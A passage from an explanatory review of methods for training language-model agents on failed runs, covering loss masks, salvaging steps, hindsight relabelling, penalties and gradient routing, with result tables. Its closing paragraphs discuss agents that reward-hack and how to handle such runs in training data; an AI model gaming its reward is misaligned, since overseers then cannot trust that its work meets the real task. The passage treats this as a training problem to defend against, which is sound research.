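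The mistakes most useful to penalise may be the hardest to label, because a critic is most likely to mislabel plausible errors. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that plausible wrong answers teach a model much more than obviously wrong ones. During one critical phase of training, an extra negative example could improve accuracy ten times as much as an extra positive one. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) builds on this by training a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning.

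### Finding what a failed run did achieve

Two methods use a loss mask and try to keep more of a failed run. Lan and colleagues start the student model from several points in an expert's failed run and let it finish the task. If the student succeeds from one of them, the expert's steps before that point were evidently good enough to allow success, and the student can train on them together with its own ending.

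If the student succeeds from one point but fails from the next, the expert probably made a mistake in between. The method then looks for a later point from which the student succeeds, and trains the student on the steps that recover from the mistake, masking everything before them. In one run, GPT-3.5 was looking for a wall lamp, clicked on a table lamp and then went back to the search page. The student could complete this task from the start but not from the table lamp's page, so it could learn from the step back.

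A single attempt from each point is a noisy test. If the student had a 50% chance from both points, it would succeed from the first and fail from the second a quarter of the time, even if the expert had done nothing wrong. Such errors do little harm, because the student still trains on steps from a run that ended well. A bigger limitation is that the developer must be able to restart the environment from any point, which is easy in a simulated shop but usually impossible on a live website.

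Lan and colleagues compared several treatments on the same expert runs, using Llama 3 8B. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. "WebShop, large" has about 11,300 expert runs and "WebShop, small" about 2,800.

| Treatment of failed expert runs | WebShop, large | WebShop, small | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on everything | 37.2 | 39.6 | 53.0 |
| Tag them as bad | 37.2 | 40.4 | 54.0 |
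| Discard them | 46.4 | 39.6 | 61.0 |
| Discard them, penalise the student's failures (ETO) | 42.0 | 37.8 | 57.5 |
| Discard them, add the student's successes | 53.6 | 41.4 | 62.5 |
| Salvage useful steps | 58.4 | 46.8 | 68.5 |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, where the student made the same number of attempts per task and salvaging added 4.8 to 6.0 points. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the mask, because salvaging also supplied successful runs for tasks that otherwise had none. Tags made almost no difference. The preference loss did worse than discarding the failures, contrary to what Song and colleagues found, though Lan and colleagues had less reason to tune a method that competed with their own.

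The second method, hindsight supervised learning, changes the goal instead of the run. In *Spinning Straw into Gold*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a 70-billion-parameter model to read an agent's run and list every goal it actually reached. If an agent told to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet instead puts a mug on the fridge, the run becomes a successful demonstration of putting a mug on the fridge. A mask covers the steps that didn't contribute to the new goal, such as opening the microwave.

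In one study, researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 agent on 800 expert runs of household tasks in ALFWorld and added the agent's own runs, treated in different ways.

| Training | Tasks solved, familiar rooms | Tasks solved, new rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Expert runs only | 62.9% | 55.2% |
| Plus preference loss (ETO) | 77.9% | 74.6% |
| Plus relabelled runs, no mask | 62.9% | 58.2% |
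| Plus relabelled runs, masked | 85.0% | 83.6% |
| Plus preference loss and masked relabelled runs | 88.4% | 92.5% |

Without the mask, relabelling barely helped. Li and colleagues think this is because a weak agent wanders back and forth, so many of its steps serve no goal. With more than 3,200 expert runs, the agent started out better, and the mask added only about 7 points. Even so, this is one of the largest published effects of a loss mask. The masked steps were mostly useless rather than wrong, so there was nothing to correct, and the benefit probably came from not imitating them.

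The table also shows that masking and penalties can work together. Which method helps more depends on the task. In WebShop, where each run can reach only one goal, the preference loss scored 69.5 and relabelling 67.0, compared with 63.8 for expert runs alone. Relabelling would probably help even less with software repair, since a failed fix for one bug rarely fixes another.

Li and colleagues checked 200 cases and found that the relabeller was right in 180. In one of its errors, the agent cooled a tomato using the fridge but never put it inside, and the relabeller set the goal as "put a cool tomato in fridge". A mask can't repair that kind of error because every step looks relevant, so the model learns to stop too early.

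### Flaws that need more than a mask

Because a mask doesn't directly discourage a mistake, a model that guesses file paths in 30% of its runs will probably keep guessing at about that rate. When the right action is known, rewriting the step lowers that rate more reliably, because the loss then favours a specific alternative. A penalty makes sense when the bad action is easy to recognise but the best alternative is not. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that a penalty may need time to work. In DPO, the penalty mainly restrains training at first and only later steers what the model learns.

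For toxic text, the SLUNG experiments support penalising only the sentences that are definitely toxic, and either masking doubtful ones or training on them with the ordinary loss.

Penalties are risky when the text contains a secret. In *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, Roger (2023) trained a small model on passwords that appeared only in examples teaching it not to output them. In this specially designed set-up, the model still guessed the passwords 13% more often than chance. A leaked password has no value as context, so the developer should remove it.

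Gradient routing, the approach behind Ward and colleagues' GRAFT method, is a way to handle flaws that a labeller misses. It confines what the model learns from marked data to chosen weights, which the developer later deletes. With masking alone, the two missed mistakes in the 40-step run train the whole model, just as good steps do. With routing, the chosen weights have already learned to predict similar mistakes from the marked examples, so the other weights should learn less from the missed ones. This works only if the missed mistakes resemble the marked ones. Routing also requires changes to the model and the training software, and deleting the chosen weights may remove some useful skills. The evidence so far comes from reward hacking, and it is unclear whether routing would help with an agent's ordinary mistakes.

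Discarding a reward-hacked run is usually better than masking the hack, because the steps that prepare for it are hard to label and the run often contains no recovery to learn from. If the agent tried an honest fix first, a developer could cut the run off before the hack and have a stronger model continue from there.
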